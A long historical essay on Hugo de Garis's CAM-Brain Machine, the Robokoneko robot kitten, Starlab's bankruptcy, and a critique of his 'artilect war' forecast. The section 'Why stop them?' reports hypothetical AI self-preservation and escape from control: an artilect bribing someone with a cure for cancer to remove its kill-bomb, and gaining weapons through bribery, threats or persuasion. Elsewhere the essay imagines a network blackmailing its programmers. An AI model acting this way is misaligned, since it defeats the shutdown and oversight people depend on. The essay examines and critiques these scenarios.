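The robot was designed to be about 25 centimetres long, with 23 motors: 14 in the legs, two in the torso, three in the neck, two in the tail, one for the mouth and one to zoom the camera. McLennan adds that it would weigh about three kilograms and have a camera for an eye, two microphones for ears, a gyroscope and touch sensors. The brain would stay in the CAM-Brain Machine and control the body by radio. The group planned to send the state of every motor back to the modules that controlled movement, so that these modules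 could react to what the legs were actually doing.

Evolving the movements on a real robot would have taken too long. At ten seconds each, the 60,000 tests for a single movement would have taken a week of continuous running, not counting the time spent picking the kitten up when it fell. McLennan points out that someone would also have had to judge each attempt by eye, and that the typical improvement from one generation to the next was about 1 per cent, too small to see.

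But the group's simulation software, Working Model 3D, was also too slow on an ordinary PC to evolve movements for the full kitten. They replaced the kitten with a simpler figure made of blocks, and set approximate starting values by hand so that evolution would not have to begin from random movements. They planned to improve the results on the full simulated kitten and finally on the real robot.

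By March 1999 the team had completed only the block stage. The block kitten could walk, veer left, bow, arch its back, stretch and do what the team called the breast stroke. People had supplied the starting values for these movements. The machine's modules would still have to reproduce the movements, perhaps for longer than their evolvable capacity allowed.

The group had still not built a physical kitten and did not want to spend tens of thousands of dollars on one until the simulations had succeeded. In January 1999, Bioprocess Online reported that the developers could not predict how the brain would perform in the robot. About a year later, de Garis and Korkin expected the kitten to be running around the laboratory in about two years. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile written during the Starlab period and published on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, says that Korkin had taken over the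 kitten at Genobyte and that a shortage of money might prevent him from finishing it. Robokoneko got as far as a mechanical design and some simulated movements.

### From modules to a brain

Building a brain from the modules posed two problems that more money would not have solved. One was specifying exactly what each module should do. According to the profile on the Goertzel website, this was the machine's main limitation, because many kinds of learning can't be specified that way. Its example is learning to deal with other minds, where there is no single correct response.

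This would soon have mattered for the kitten, whose planned behaviours, according to McLennan, included sitting, pouncing, playing with a ball, meowing with various emotions and having a short attention span. An engineer can draw a target curve for a knee joint during a sit. But playing with a ball has no single target curve, because the right movements depend on where the ball goes, and a short attention span is a tendency to stop doing other things rather than a movement. Each would have to be broken down into small jobs with known outputs, and doing that is a large part of designing a mind.

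McLennan also thought it inefficient to evolve one module per behaviour, since playing with a ball includes walking, and walking includes bending a knee. He partly defended the approach by citing research on infants, which suggested that skills learned in one movement don't transfer automatically to another. Nature may be just as wasteful, but the waste matters more when a person has to spend half an hour on every module.

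The other problem was how to connect the modules. De Garis favored evolution because, he argued, people could not design a network as complex as a single module of about 1,000 neurons. Yet he expected people to design the connections among tens of thousands of modules. McLennan noticed the contradiction and found it odd that no one seemed to have considered evolving the connections too.

That would have been difficult. In a brain of 10,000 modules with four outputs each, naming the source of one input takes 16 bits. With 188 inputs per module, the list of connections would be about 30 million bits long, roughly 330 times the length of a module's chromosome. Scoring each version would mean running the whole brain in a robot or a simulation of one, which was already too slow for a single leg movement. So the project had no practical way to evolve the architecture, and it had no method for designing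 it by hand.

De Garis and colleagues planned to learn from small systems of about ten modules. One proposed system would recognise handwritten capital letters. Some modules would detect features, such as three lines meeting at the left edge, others would combine the features with AND and OR, and a final group would pick the letter with the strongest signal. They warned that this final group "might not be trivial" to build from CoDi modules. Another proposed system was a simple nervous system that would turn movements on and off depending on whether its surroundings were bright, dark, noisy or quiet. The plan was sensible because it would have shown early which modules worked together. In early 2001 de Garis's team was still evolving modules one at a time.

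The published modules suggest that such a test might have exposed two problems. Each module evolved with clean, regular inputs, but in a brain it would receive the output of other modules, including their stray spikes and late changes. The modules also respond slowly. The switch and both detectors produced no output for the first 24 to 35 ticks. If every module took 30 ticks to respond to a change, a signal would take 600 ticks to pass through 20 of them. In a full brain of 32,768 modules, 600 ticks would last about two seconds, even if the machine ran the modules in the best possible order.

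### Circuits made by hand

After de Garis left Japan, Buller continued at ATR, and the work moved away from evolving modules whose inner workings were unknown. *Pulsed para-neural network (PPNN) synthesis in a 3-D cellular automata space* (Buller, Eeckhaut and Joachimczak, 2002) describes circuits built from three kinds of cell. Red cells count pulses much as CoDi's neurons do. In yellow cells, a pulse on one input blocks the pulses on the others. Strings of blue cells act as axons.

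These circuits were more ambitious than the evolved ones. They included an adjustable timer, a circuit that recognised where an object was, a neuron that responded to stronger excitation by changing how often it fired, and an associative memory that learned through reward. The memory stored information in the timing of pulses circulating in closed loops, much as de Garis and colleagues had speculated that learning modules might. The researchers could explain how this memory worked, but not how the line detector did.

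Buller and colleagues describe their method as synthesis and mention special tools for it, but their summary doesn't say to what extent a person placed the cells. The next paper, Eeckhaut and Van Campenhout's *Handcrafting pulsed neural networks for the CAM-brain machine* (2003), presented at a conference in Oita, Japan, was explicitly about designing circuits by hand. The machine's whole purpose was to make such work unnecessary, and evolution had produced the logic circuits, timers, detectors and one-bit memory of 1998 to 2001.

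## 2000 to 2002: Starlab and the end of the project

By the time Genobyte delivered the first CAM-Brain Machine in 1999, de Garis had wanted to leave Japan for more than two years. He says he couldn't leave earlier because ATR had just approved the money to build it. He left a few months before the machines worked well enough for real experiments.

### Leaving ATR

In *The Artilect War*, de Garis complains that his manager allowed only one person per project, which left him lonely and with nobody to discuss the work with. He pushed until he got an assistant for 1996, Gers, who designed CoDi and then left for a doctorate in Switzerland. The manager then went back to the old rule. The rule can't have been absolute, because Andrzej Buller was working on CoDi at ATR by 1999. But it fitted badly with the plan for the brain, which assumed that four people would spend two years specifying 32,768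 modules, a job that would have taken one person eight years.

De Garis had also come to despise Japanese culture, and thinks the laboratory put up with him because he made it famous. The final break was over authorship. He accuses his manager of adding his name to subordinates' papers without contributing to them, and says relations soured quickly after he refused to add the manager's name to one of his own papers.

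Even without the quarrel with his manager, de Garis could probably have stayed at ATR only about a year longer than he did. ATR let him stay until the end of 1999, when about two thirds of the division's 100 or so researchers also had to leave, so he felt only half fired. He blames the departures on Japan's poor economy in the 1990s, which made the division's research look too speculative to fund. ATR closed the division, its Human Information Processing Research Laboratories, on 28 February 2001.

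De Garis's second wife died in January 2000. In February he joined Starlab in Brussels, the city where he had taken his doctorate, to continue the same work.

### A laboratory where 100 years meant nothing

Walter De Brouwer, a Belgian entrepreneur with a background in linguistics, founded Starlab in 1996 with Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab. Both men invested in it. Starlab took about two years to get going, and the European Commission paid for the feasibility study and the business plan.

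De Brouwer wanted a laboratory for "blue sky" research, with no particular product in view, modelled on Bell Labs and Xerox PARC. Starlab's motto was "a place where 100 years means nothing". An artificial brain fit in with its other subjects, which included intelligent clothing, stem cells, protein folding and the possibility of time travel, according to *Starlab*, a post by christaltman on the website Physics Forums.

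Private investors funded Starlab, whereas a telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs and a copier company paid for Xerox PARC. Starlab's investors were supposed to get their money back from patents and spin-off companies, but those take years to earn anything, and meanwhile the laboratory had to pay more than 100 scientists. It lost a crucial group of investors when the dot-com bubble burst, and it closed on 12 June 2001.

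Starlab's Spanish branch survived. Ana Maiques says in a Biocat interview, *We want our brain stimulation technology to become an at-home treatment*, that she and her colleagues in Barcelona took over the subsidiary when the Belgian company went bankrupt. They concentrated on aerospace and neuroscience and looked for research they could sell. Contracts with the European Space Agency and private clients, along with European public money, kept them going. This suggests that Starlab failed in Brussels mainly because it depended on investors' patience, although the Barcelona group also gave up most of the original subjects, including the artificial brain.

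In 2000 de Garis won a million-dollar grant from the Brussels government to build an artificial brain that would give a small robot hundreds of behaviours. But the profile *Hugo de Garis*, written while he was at Starlab, describes "serious funding problems" and says that the laboratory paid his salary but did not support the project as fully as it needed. It is unclear whether the grant came before or after these problems, or how much of it Starlab received.

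### One side of a dispute

Starlab bought a CAM-Brain Machine early in 2000, for about $500,000 by de Garis's account, and received it that summer. In the summer of 2002, de Garis wrote an account of what happened next, which Broderick (2002) forwarded to a mailing list in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. By then de Garis was bitter towards both Korkin and De Brouwer and held both responsible. He doesn't name them, but calls Korkin his "hardware colleague" and De Brouwer the CEO. Neither man seems to have published his own version.

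According to de Garis, Starlab's first premises did not have enough air conditioning for the machine, and switching it on frequently cut off the power to the whole building. This is a little surprising, because the machine's stated consumption was 1.5 kilowatts, about as much as a fan heater, or 6.5 amps at Belgium's 230 volts. Either the old wiring was already close to its limit or the machine had an electrical fault. De Garis blames the building, and says the machine worked fine once Starlab had moved to larger premises with proper wiring and cooling.

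He dates the move to November 2001, but Starlab had closed five months earlier, so the date can't be right if he used the machine there. He probably meant November 2000, which would fit *The Artilect War*, where he wrote in early 2001 that his team had recently started using the machine.

De Garis thinks De Brouwer had by then decided that the machine was a dud. De Garis emailed him that it now worked and met its specifications, but believes he was too stressed to read the emails. Starlab had still not paid Korkin the full price. Korkin sent De Brouwer a threatening email, which only made De Brouwer angrier. Later Korkin switched the machine off from Colorado, through the internet connection he used to update its firmware.

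De Garis was in a poor position to mediate. He had put $100,000 of his own money into Starlab and did not want to confront the man who was looking after it. In the middle of 2001, Starlab seemed likely to get a bridge loan. Part of it would pay Korkin, who would then switch the machine back on. De Garis left for his summer conferences expecting the matter to be settled when he returned, but Starlab went bankrupt.

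He says he saw the machine running for only about a month in all. He remained impressed by it and insists that it did evolve modules in a few seconds.

Even in this hostile account, both men had understandable reasons for their actions. The buyer had reason to hold back the last payment if he believed the machine didn't work, and blacking out the building would have made a bad impression. Korkin's very small company had built only four of these machines, so an unpaid balance on one could have been a large part of its income. De Garis does not give the size of the balance, the date Korkin switched the machine off, or the terms of the contract, so it isn't possible to tell which man was in the wrong or whether Korkin had a right to switch it off.

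### Where the four machines went

The first machine stayed at ATR. A Belgian speech-processing laboratory, which de Garis does not name, bought the second and later passed it to a Belgian bioinformatics company. Starlab had the third, and Korkin kept the fourth in Boulder. Two of the four machines were in Belgium, and de Garis wrote in early 2001 that the country was "in a sense the world leader in this field".

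A year and a half later, de Garis thought the machines in Japan and Belgium were probably sitting unused and that Korkin was perhaps playing with his. He was guessing, since he and Korkin no longer exchanged emails. Eeckhaut and Van Campenhout were still publishing hand-made circuits for the design in 2003, so some interest in it survived, but publishing circuits did not require a working machine. De Garis does not say who got Starlab's machine when the company's assets were sold.

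Korkin was still trying to find customers around 2001. *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, a short profile of the company, describes him in a basement office in Boulder with a machine running. It says Genobyte, under its licence from ATR, was offering the machine to other research groups for demanding analytical work. The profile does not mention the dispute with Starlab.

Korkin also showed the visitor a simulation of Robokoneko, the robot kitten, walking, jumping and prancing across his laptop screen. The article says that this behaviour evolved within the machine's neural network, but it quotes a different explanation from Korkin, who treated the sequence of motor actions as the chromosome and bred the kitten over several thousand generations. The method he describes evolves a list of movements and does not need any neurons. The simulation was an advance on the block figure of 1999,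 but it doesn't show that evolved modules could control a kitten.

### What the bankruptcy explains

In the text that Broderick forwarded, de Garis gives two explanations for the end of the project. At the start he says it "died prematurely" because Starlab went bankrupt. A few paragraphs later he says Korkin killed the research by switching off the machine. The two explanations are compatible, since the dispute over payment stopped the machine and the bankruptcy removed both de Garis's job and the money that might have restarted it.

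However, the project had already lost more time to the machine's late arrival. If Korkin had delivered it by the end of 1997, as the contract required, de Garis would have had it for two years before he left Japan. Instead, he spent the project's best-funded years waiting for it and got it just as he came to depend on an unstable company.

More time on the machine would have helped, but the lack of it does not explain why the group had not built a brain, or even a small part of one. De Garis saw the machine running for a month. In four weeks, one engineer working 40 hours a week could have specified 320 modules at the planned half-hour each, and the machine could have evolved them all in 96 minutes, even at 18 seconds per module. That month, his team was still finding out which modules would evolve at all. A month is a short time to learn a new machine, and this one may have run with interruptions,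 but the half-hour estimate was far too optimistic for people who were still learning how to do the work.

The group also didn't need the machine to try out a small system. De Garis and his colleagues had said in 1998 that they would begin with systems of about ten modules. On one ordinary PC, at roughly 13 million cell updates a second, evolving ten modules and then running them together would have taken:

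829 billion ÷ 13 million per second ≈ 64,000 seconds, or 18 hours, for each module

10 modules × 18 hours ≈ 7.5 days

10 × 13,824 cells ≈ 138,000 cells, which the PC could update about 94 times a second

A test of 1,000 ticks on the whole system would therefore have taken about 11 seconds. The 18 hours would cover a full run of 60,000 tests, but some of the simulated modules had needed only a few thousand. Buller's volunteers in Gdansk had already shown that home computers could do this kind of work.

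This would have been far too slow for a brain of 10,000 modules, but fast enough to test whether ten modules worked together. The small group understandably put off this test while it waited for a machine that was always supposed to arrive within months. As a result, it entered the crisis of 2001 without knowing whether its modules could be combined, and it could show a sponsor only single circuits. De Garis knew this was a problem, and wrote that year that he still had no artificial brain "to show off to people" and that some journalists were getting impatient.

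In *RE*, a reply on the mailing list to which Broderick had forwarded the account, Hales (2002) suspected that the method would not have worked even with more money and time. He wondered whether de Garis was relying on huge amounts of optimisation because he had missed something basic about how brains are structured, and suggested that de Garis could learn more from how an embryo's brain develops. Hales offered this as a feeling, without a detailed argument, but it concerns the least developed part of the plan, the design of the brain's overall structure. The bankruptcy ended the project before anyone could test his suspicion.

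De Garis never again wanted to depend on someone who could "kill a decade's work" by cutting off his access to a machine. By the summer of 2002 he was at Utah State University, where he and his assistants had learned to program the chips themselves. He consoled himself that chips were improving so quickly that he would have had to replace the first machine every five years anyway. Before the collapse he had begun discussing a successor with another American engineer, who thought a machine 1,000 times as powerful could be built in about four years for a few million dollars.

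He still believed that the brain "could have happened in 2001/2002", but in early 2001 he had planned to spend the next year or so evolving modules one at a time. His team would then connect tens of modules, and later hundreds and thousands, which he expected to take several more years. If the machine had run without interruption and everything else had gone to plan, the team would have been starting to connect its first few dozen modules at about the time he made that claim.

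## 1996 to 2005: the argument for an artilect war

The project's collapse did little to change de Garis's forecast of a war, because he thought somebody else would build an artificial brain if he failed. He had set up a website in 1996, posted essays about the forecast there and asked readers to email him their objections. In his 2001 manuscript, *The Artilect War*, he expanded the essays into a full argument and answered some of the emails. ETC Books published the book in 2005, and de Garis summarized the argument in a 2008 conference paper.

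He does not number his premises, but they come down to six:

1. By about 2020, engineers will be able to store one bit of information on a single atom, so an object the size of an apple could hold about 10²⁴ bits.
2. Once brain scientists have worked out how brains produce intelligence, engineers can use this capacity to build artilects.
3. Nobody can be sure how artilects would treat people, and they might exterminate them.
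4. People will divide deeply over whether to build artilects. The Cosmists will want to, and the Terrans will want to stop them.
5. The Terrans can win only while there are no artilects, so they will attack the Cosmists before it is too late.
6. A major war with the weapons of the late 21st century will kill billions of people, which de Garis calls "gigadeath".

De Garis's confidence that the war would happen varied. Den Otter (1999), a mailing list contributor, quoted him in *Artilects & stuff* as calling it "almost inevitable" before the end of the century. In February 2001, de Garis (2001) wrote in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* that he saw "no way out" of it. But in the manuscript, he replied to a reader who had called him a quack that the war was not certain to happen.

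Because the argument has six steps, small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of being right, given the ones before it, the war would have a 53 per cent chance of coming about in this way. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, each step would need about a 98 per cent chance of being right.

### A war among people or a war with machines

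De Garis forecasts that artilects may exterminate humanity and that people will fight each other over whether to build them. He calls a war between people and artilects a "species dominance war" and uses "artilect war" only for the conflict among humans.

A war between people over artilects and the destruction of humanity by artilects are separate forecasts, and either could come true without the other. People might kill each other out of fear of artilects that then turn out to be harmless. Or a machine might become vastly intelligent within months and wipe out humanity before anyone had organised a Terran movement.

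One of his correspondents raised this second possibility, and de Garis said that no other question had made him think so hard. He defined the "climbing time" as the number of years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the start of explosive growth. If the climbing time was less than about five years, he said, there would be no artilect war, because the two camps wouldn't have time to form. He expected the climb to take at least ten years and probably decades, since he thought scientists would have to work out the brain piece by piece. He thought it would begin no earlier than 2030, and admitted that he might be wrong about all this.

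Very slow progress would also be a problem for the forecast. De Garis says people would get used to clever machines as long as nobody got hurt. He therefore expects some shocking incident to turn the public against them, such as a household robot that poisons its owners or a network that blackmails its programmers. So a war between humans requires progress slow enough for both sides to arm but alarming enough that people do not adjust to it. The danger from the artilects themselves depends on neither condition.

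### From an apple to an asteroid

De Garis gets his date of 2020 from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. If transistors keep shrinking, they will eventually reach the size of atoms. A single atom could then represent 0 in its ordinary state and 1 when it has extra energy.

An atom is about a tenth of a nanometre across, so the surface of a chip one centimetre square has room for 10⁸ × 10⁸ = 10¹⁶ atoms. Reaching 10²⁴ atoms takes 100 million such layers, stacked into a cube. Moore's law describes circuits on the surface of a chip, so it does not predict the other layers.

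De Garis relies on reversible computing to avoid the heat that ordinary circuits give off, partly because they destroy information. If an AND gate outputs 0, for example, its inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10. In the 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information releases heat, and de Garis says that a solid block of atomic-scale circuits doing this would explode. A reversible gate has as many outputs as inputs, and its inputs can always be worked out from its outputs. A computer made of such gates could work out an answer, copy it, and then run backwards to its starting state, in principle giving off almost no heat.

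If that worked, a computer could be a solid object of any size. De Garis imagined one made from an asteroid of 10⁴⁰ atoms and assembled by molecular machines, which he expected between 2020 and 2030. The first premise needs two new technologies besides smaller transistors, and neither had a record of steady progress like Moore's law.

He then compares these computers with a brain, counting how many bits each can change per second:

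| | Parts | Changes per second for each part | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁵ connections between neurons | 10 | 10¹⁶ |
| Apple-sized artilect | 10²⁴ atoms | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁹ |
| Asteroid-sized artilect | 10⁴⁰ atoms | 10¹⁵ | 10⁵⁵ |

By this count the apple has 10²³ times the capacity of a brain and the asteroid 10³⁹ times. In 2008 de Garis used a smaller asteroid, with a total of 10⁵², and said he had proved that artilects would have "mental capacities" trillions of trillions of times above the human level. But he had only calculated how fast bits could change. He conceded in his February 2001 essay that speed and size are not the same as intelligence, and called them prerequisites for it. The 2008 paper also contains a counterexample, since he wrote that the best supercomputers were close to the brain's 10¹⁶ but still far from intelligent by human standards.

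Some of the claims about speed also fail on physical grounds. De Garis reckons that a doctorate takes 4 years of 50 weeks, 5 days a week and 8 hours a day, or 28.8 million seconds. A machine thinking a million times faster than a person would finish in about 29 seconds. He adds that an asteroid-sized artilect could spread the work over its whole brain and finish in picoseconds (trillionths of a second) or less. But light takes a millisecond, or a billion picoseconds, to cross an asteroid 300 kilometres wide, so the problem could not even reach the far side in that time.

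De Garis relies on brain science to turn capacity into intelligence. His best argument is that nature already produces intelligence from ordinary matter. When a pregnant woman eats, molecules from her food assemble themselves into a baby who will be intelligent and conscious. He concludes that scientists will be able to copy this process sooner or later. That is a good reason to expect machines of human intelligence eventually, though it does not give a date.

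For anything beyond that, he suggests finding the brain features that go with a high IQ, plotting them on a graph and extending the line. A line drawn through human brains is weak evidence about machines far outside their range. But a machine with ordinary human intelligence that thought a million times faster would frighten a great many people, so the war argument does not need machines trillions of times as intelligent as humans.

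### Why build them?

De Garis gives the Cosmists six arguments. Four are reasons to build artilects, and two are reasons to expect companies and armies to build them anyway.

De Garis finds the argument about scale the strongest. A person lives about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and has a trillion trillion stars. An artilect could live indefinitely, travel between the stars and understand things no human brain can, so to a Cosmist, human survival matters little in comparison.

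De Garis illustrates his argument with a story. A visitor with godlike technology comes to Earth three billion years ago, when all life is bacteria, and changes their DNA so that they can never evolve into multicellular life. There will never be plants, animals, Einstein or Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis argues that if this would have been a tragedy, so would stopping evolution at the human level. He says people can't judge what artilects might create, just as a mouse can't study general relativity. He acknowledges that larger creatures later ate vast numbers of bacteria.

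Anyone who thinks the visitor did wrong accepts that more matters than the interests of the existing species. But bacteria had no wishes for the visitor to consider, and they survived the rise of larger creatures, whereas the Cosmists would risk the lives of everyone on Earth. The visitor's change was also permanent. A ban on artilects that later generations could lift would only delay them, and a delay of a few centuries hardly matters on a scale of three billion years. So the argument from scale supports waiting at least as well as taking the risk now.

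The next two arguments are religious. De Garis thinks many scientists feel the same longing as believers but can't accept miracles or an afterlife. He argues that building godlike machines would give them something to worship that fits what they know. He expects this religion to produce fanatics, as older ones have, and imagines leaders who value one artilect above a trillion trillion people. He offers no reason why a being's worth should grow with its capacity. If it did, a supercomputer that matched the brain's 10¹⁶ changes per second would already be worth about as much as a person.

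De Garis also argues that curiosity is in human genes, because ancestors who explored their surroundings learned faster and survived. He predicts that once the world is rich and at peace, people will be bored and want a great new project. This may explain why some people would want to build artilects, but they can satisfy their curiosity in many less dangerous ways.

The arguments about economic and military pressure are more convincing as forecasts. De Garis expects household robots, teaching machines and conversational computers to become the world's largest industry, with millions of jobs depending on it. He calls the result "creeping Cosmism", because he thinks nearly every institution will want its computers to be a little smarter to solve its next problem.

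De Garis argues that military research would be even harder to stop. He repeats his 1990 argument about an arms race, now with the United States and China as the rivals, and says public protest would only make the work more secret. He also says the laboratories might become more extreme, because researchers who grew alarmed would resign, leaving a higher proportion of Cosmists, who might then prefer to hire people who agreed with them.

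### Why stop them?

The Terran case is based on self-defence. A jury will sympathise with someone who shoots a burglar to stop him from killing a family, and Terrans apply the same reasoning to the whole species. They argue that the only way to be certain that artilects will never exterminate humanity is never to build them, and that if the Cosmists won't stop, killing a few million of them is better than risking billions of lives.

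De Garis argues that engineers would have to evolve anything as complex as a brain, as he did with his modules, so they could not predict its behaviour or quantify the risk. Terrans can therefore oppose building artilects without showing that they would be hostile. De Garis expects Terrans to be horrified when Cosmists start discussing how much risk of extinction is "acceptable".

De Garis's replies to readers who suggested safeguards add a lot to the Terran case. One reader proposed putting a bomb inside every artilect. De Garis answered that an artilect who knew about its bomb would want it removed, and could offer somebody a cure for cancer in return. A bomb would also be little use against an intelligent network, because destroying the network might destroy the economy that depended on it.

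Another reader proposed keeping artilects away from weapons. De Garis thought they could still get access to them by bribery, threats or persuasion. An artilect with almost no contact with the world would be safer, but there would be little point in building it. He also thought that testing artilects in the factory was dangerous, because one might become uncontrollable during the test.

These replies show that each safeguard could fail, though not that it would. They also assume that the artilect wants to survive or gain power. De Garis states this assumption when he discusses the bomb, where he assumes "a survival instinct", but he does not explain why engineers could not build a useful machine without one.

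Terrans would also object to the Cosmists' selfishness, since everyone would share the danger. De Garis also thinks people have an inherited fear of anything strange. That fear would be a reason for a ban even if the machines were harmless, because billions of people would have to live with it.

The weak point is the demand for zero risk, because the Terrans can avoid one risk completely only by accepting others. A ban might fail, and enforcing it might start the war that de Garis predicts.

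### The grain of sugar

Many readers told de Garis that he had left out a third group, people who might add computer parts to their own brains. These Cyborgs could become artilects themselves, so there would be no separate species to fear. In 2001 he treated them mainly as a branch of the Cosmists. By 2008 he described them as a third camp, perhaps with its own political party, but he still thought they would make the conflict worse.

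De Garis gives the example of a mother who has a computer the size of a grain of sugar put into her newborn baby's brain. He says the grain has trillions of times the capacity of the brain around it. His own figures imply an even larger difference. The roughly 10²¹ atoms in a cubic millimetre could change 10³⁶ bits a second, 10²⁰ times as many as a brain. Almost everything that happens in the child's head would happen in the grain. He thinks the mother has in effect killed her baby and replaced it with "an artilect in human disguise".

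Terrans would hate such Cyborgs as much as they hated artilects. They would also become more paranoid, because a Cyborg could look exactly like a human being. Converting people into Cyborgs could prevent a war only if everybody converted at the same speed, which de Garis thinks is out of the question. Millions would refuse, and poor countries could not afford the conversion as soon as rich ones.

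De Garis is probably right that people would not all change together. But his grain of sugar is an extreme case, and like his asteroid, it relies on inferring intelligence from capacity. Someone does not stop being a person because their memory chip holds more than their brain. People could also begin with much weaker implants, and de Garis admits that the human and machine parts of early Cyborgs might contribute about equally. A society that had lived with such people for decades might not divide as sharply as he expects.

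### A show of hands

De Garis's evidence that people will divide deeply comes from his lectures. At the end, he asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects "despite the risk that they might decide, in a highly advanced form," to wipe it out. He expected about 10 per cent to vote for building them, but the vote was usually about 50/50, and otherwise 60/40 one way or the other.

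The voters had chosen to hear a lecture about artilects and had just listened to someone who builds artificial brains. The question allowed only a yes or no answer, so nobody could vote for a delay or a limit on how intelligent the machines should be. De Garis does not say how many votes he held or how large the audiences were.

De Garis also considered that listeners might have been voting almost at random, because the ideas were new to most of them. To test this, he gave the Terran arguments more emphasis and described the horrors of gigadeath more vividly. The vote stayed near the middle, and he concluded that the split was real. However, changing the lecture would not affect random votes either. If 100 people each tossed a coin, the split would fall within the range he reports, 40/60 to 60/40, about 96 per cent of the time.

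Conversations with his listeners gave De Garis better evidence. Many told him that they felt strongly both ways, and only a minority clearly took one side. He takes this as a sign of a bitter conflict to come, but it could equally be a sign against one, because people who feel the pull of both sides may be readier to compromise than people who feel only one. In September 1999, den Otter decided, "Guess I am a Terran then", and added that it sounded a bit Luddite. The remark doesn't suggest that den Otter was preparing to kill Cosmists.

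In the manuscript, de Garis expects most people to side with the Terrans once the danger seems real, and every government to follow them. War then breaks out because a small minority refuses to give up, so his account does not use the even split.

### Striking first

De Garis describes two ways the war could start. In 2001 he expected a series of incidents to lead to a worldwide ban. The Cosmists would then go underground, and a few hundred of them would set up a secret asteroid colony disguised as a mining company or a religious order. There they would build artilects and a weapon to protect themselves, such as an artificial plague. When the Terrans found out, each side would be able to destroy the other.

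In the 2008 paper, the war begins on Earth. Political parties form, and people murder the heads of robot companies and set fire to their factories. The Terrans then seize a world government and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Cosmists, who expected this, strike back.

De Garis compares the standoff in the 2001 version to the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. That one lasted for decades without a nuclear war, so the comparison does not obviously support his forecast. His best reason for expecting war is that the Terrans, unlike either superpower, could not put off an attack indefinitely. Every year of waiting would bring the Cosmists closer to having an artilect, and once they had one, the Terrans would have no chance.

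The argument works well only if the war is small. Suppose there are 6 billion people, 5 million of them Cosmists. If the Terrans can prevent extermination by killing only the Cosmists, they save lives on average whenever the risk of extermination is above 5 million ÷ 6 billion, or 1 in 1,200. If the war kills 3 billion people, the risk has to be above 1 in 2. De Garis says the chance of extermination "may be remote". A Terran could reply that extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, so even a small risk of it is worse than billions of deaths.

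But de Garis does not expect the war to remove the risk. Even if the Terrans won, he says, a new generation of Cosmists would try again after a few decades, perhaps several times, until they succeeded. A Terran general who believed the whole forecast would be sacrificing billions of people only to delay the artilects. Leaders sometimes start wars that make no sense by their own standards, so the war could still happen, but de Garis can't present it as the logical result of what the Terrans want.

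### Counting the dead

De Garis gets his figure of billions of deaths by extending a graph of people killed in major wars to the late 21st century. He puts the toll of the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million, the First World War at 20 million and the Second World War at 50 to 100 million.

The arithmetic is correct. The number of deaths grew by a factor of 50 to 100 in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945, and the same growth over the next 130 years gives 2.5 to 10 billion deaths in 2075. However, the graph includes only three wars. It leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864 and killed at least 20 million people by most estimates. With that war included, the number of deaths hardly rose between the 1860s and 1918. The graph also has no war from the half-century after 1945, when weapons became far more destructive but no war killed as many people as the Second World War.

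His other figure is the total number of people killed for political reasons in the 20th century. He put it at 200 million in 2001 and 300 million in 2008, without explaining the increase. The total includes purges and genocides over a hundred years, so it isn't comparable to the deaths in one war.

A war that killed billions is still possible, because nuclear weapons alone might do it. But the curve only shows how many people would die if a major war happened. De Garis calls gigadeath the characteristic toll of any major war late in the century, whatever its cause, so the figure makes an artilect war more frightening but is not evidence that one will happen.

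### Eight ways out

In 1990 de Garis had suggested a skeleton world government, a ban, and sending the Cosmists to a distant planet. By 2001 he had given up on all three. He did not expect a world state within the next few decades. He thought a ban would only drive the Cosmists into hiding, and that the Terrans would hunt down any exiles. By 2008 he expected a world government by the middle of the century, but he saw it only as something the Terrans would seize before the killing started.

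At the end of the manuscript he lists eight ways in which humanity might avoid a catastrophe and rejects them all:

| Way out | Why de Garis rejects it |
|---|---|
| The Terrans quickly kill a few million Cosmists | The Cosmists will see the conflict coming first and prepare |
| Artilects develop gradually, ignore people and leave Earth | Terran leaders would not take the risk |
| Cosmism becomes unpopular and dies out | A few hundred determined Cosmists would be enough |
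| Everybody becomes a Cyborg | Millions would refuse |
| The Cosmists escape into space and die there | They would plan too well, and the Terrans would hunt them |
| The Cosmists escape and build artilects, which leave the solar system | The Terrans would invent a faster missile and catch them |
| The Cosmists escape and build artilects, which die out or kill each other | The Terrans would not rely on this |
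| Older artilects from elsewhere in the universe destroy the new ones | They would probably prefer the new artilects to people |

De Garis is less sure about two of these scenarios than his conclusion suggests. He calls it "definitely" plausible that artilects will develop gradually, ignore people and leave. He also says that the Cosmists might really escape and the artilects then depart. He objects to the gradual scenario on the grounds that the Terrans would not tolerate the risk. But if the change is slow enough, enough people may never agree to fight at the same time.

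De Garis's objection to the escape contradicts his story of the war. He rules out the escape by arguing that billions of people on Earth would have far more ingenuity than a small colony and would soon develop the better weapon. But in his story, the war starts because a colony of a few hundred people develops a weapon better than anything on Earth.

Abbott (2012), in *Transhumanism's Dark Side*, reports a friendlier version of the escape, proposed by the transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco. The Cosmists could move to the stars and leave an embassy behind for any Terrans who wanted to join them later. Prisco was also confident that the Cosmists would not start a war, because he thought people were becoming gentler and kinder to animals. Abbott likes the idea of the two camps living apart but doubts that people are becoming gentler, citing the size of the modern meat industry. Even if Prisco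 were right about the Cosmists, a war could still start, because in the 2008 version the Terrans attack first. The Terrans would have to accept the embassy, and de Garis thinks they never would, since artilects could return from any distance.

De Garis does not include a treaty among the eight, although he comes close to describing a successful one. He expects countries to disagree about a ban at first, partly because a country like Japan might lose a large part of its income if its competitors ignored it. But he thinks probably every country would eventually adopt Terran policies. He says little about how governments might enforce the ban, apart from spying on suspected researchers.

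De Garis worries that people may be able to build artilects in their basements, in which case enforcing a ban would require something like a police state. But when he explains why the Cosmists need a colony, he says that individuals on Earth are unlikely to have the equipment to build an artilect and that only a well-organised group could build one. Inspectors would be much more likely to find such a group than one person in a basement.

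## 1997 to 2010: a builder who warned about the work, and the replies

De Garis wanted to build the machines that he expected people to fight over, and readers of his website often asked him why he didn't stop. In his 2001 manuscript, he answers that he is on both sides: "publicly I'm Terran", because he is raising the alarm, and "privately I'm Cosmist".

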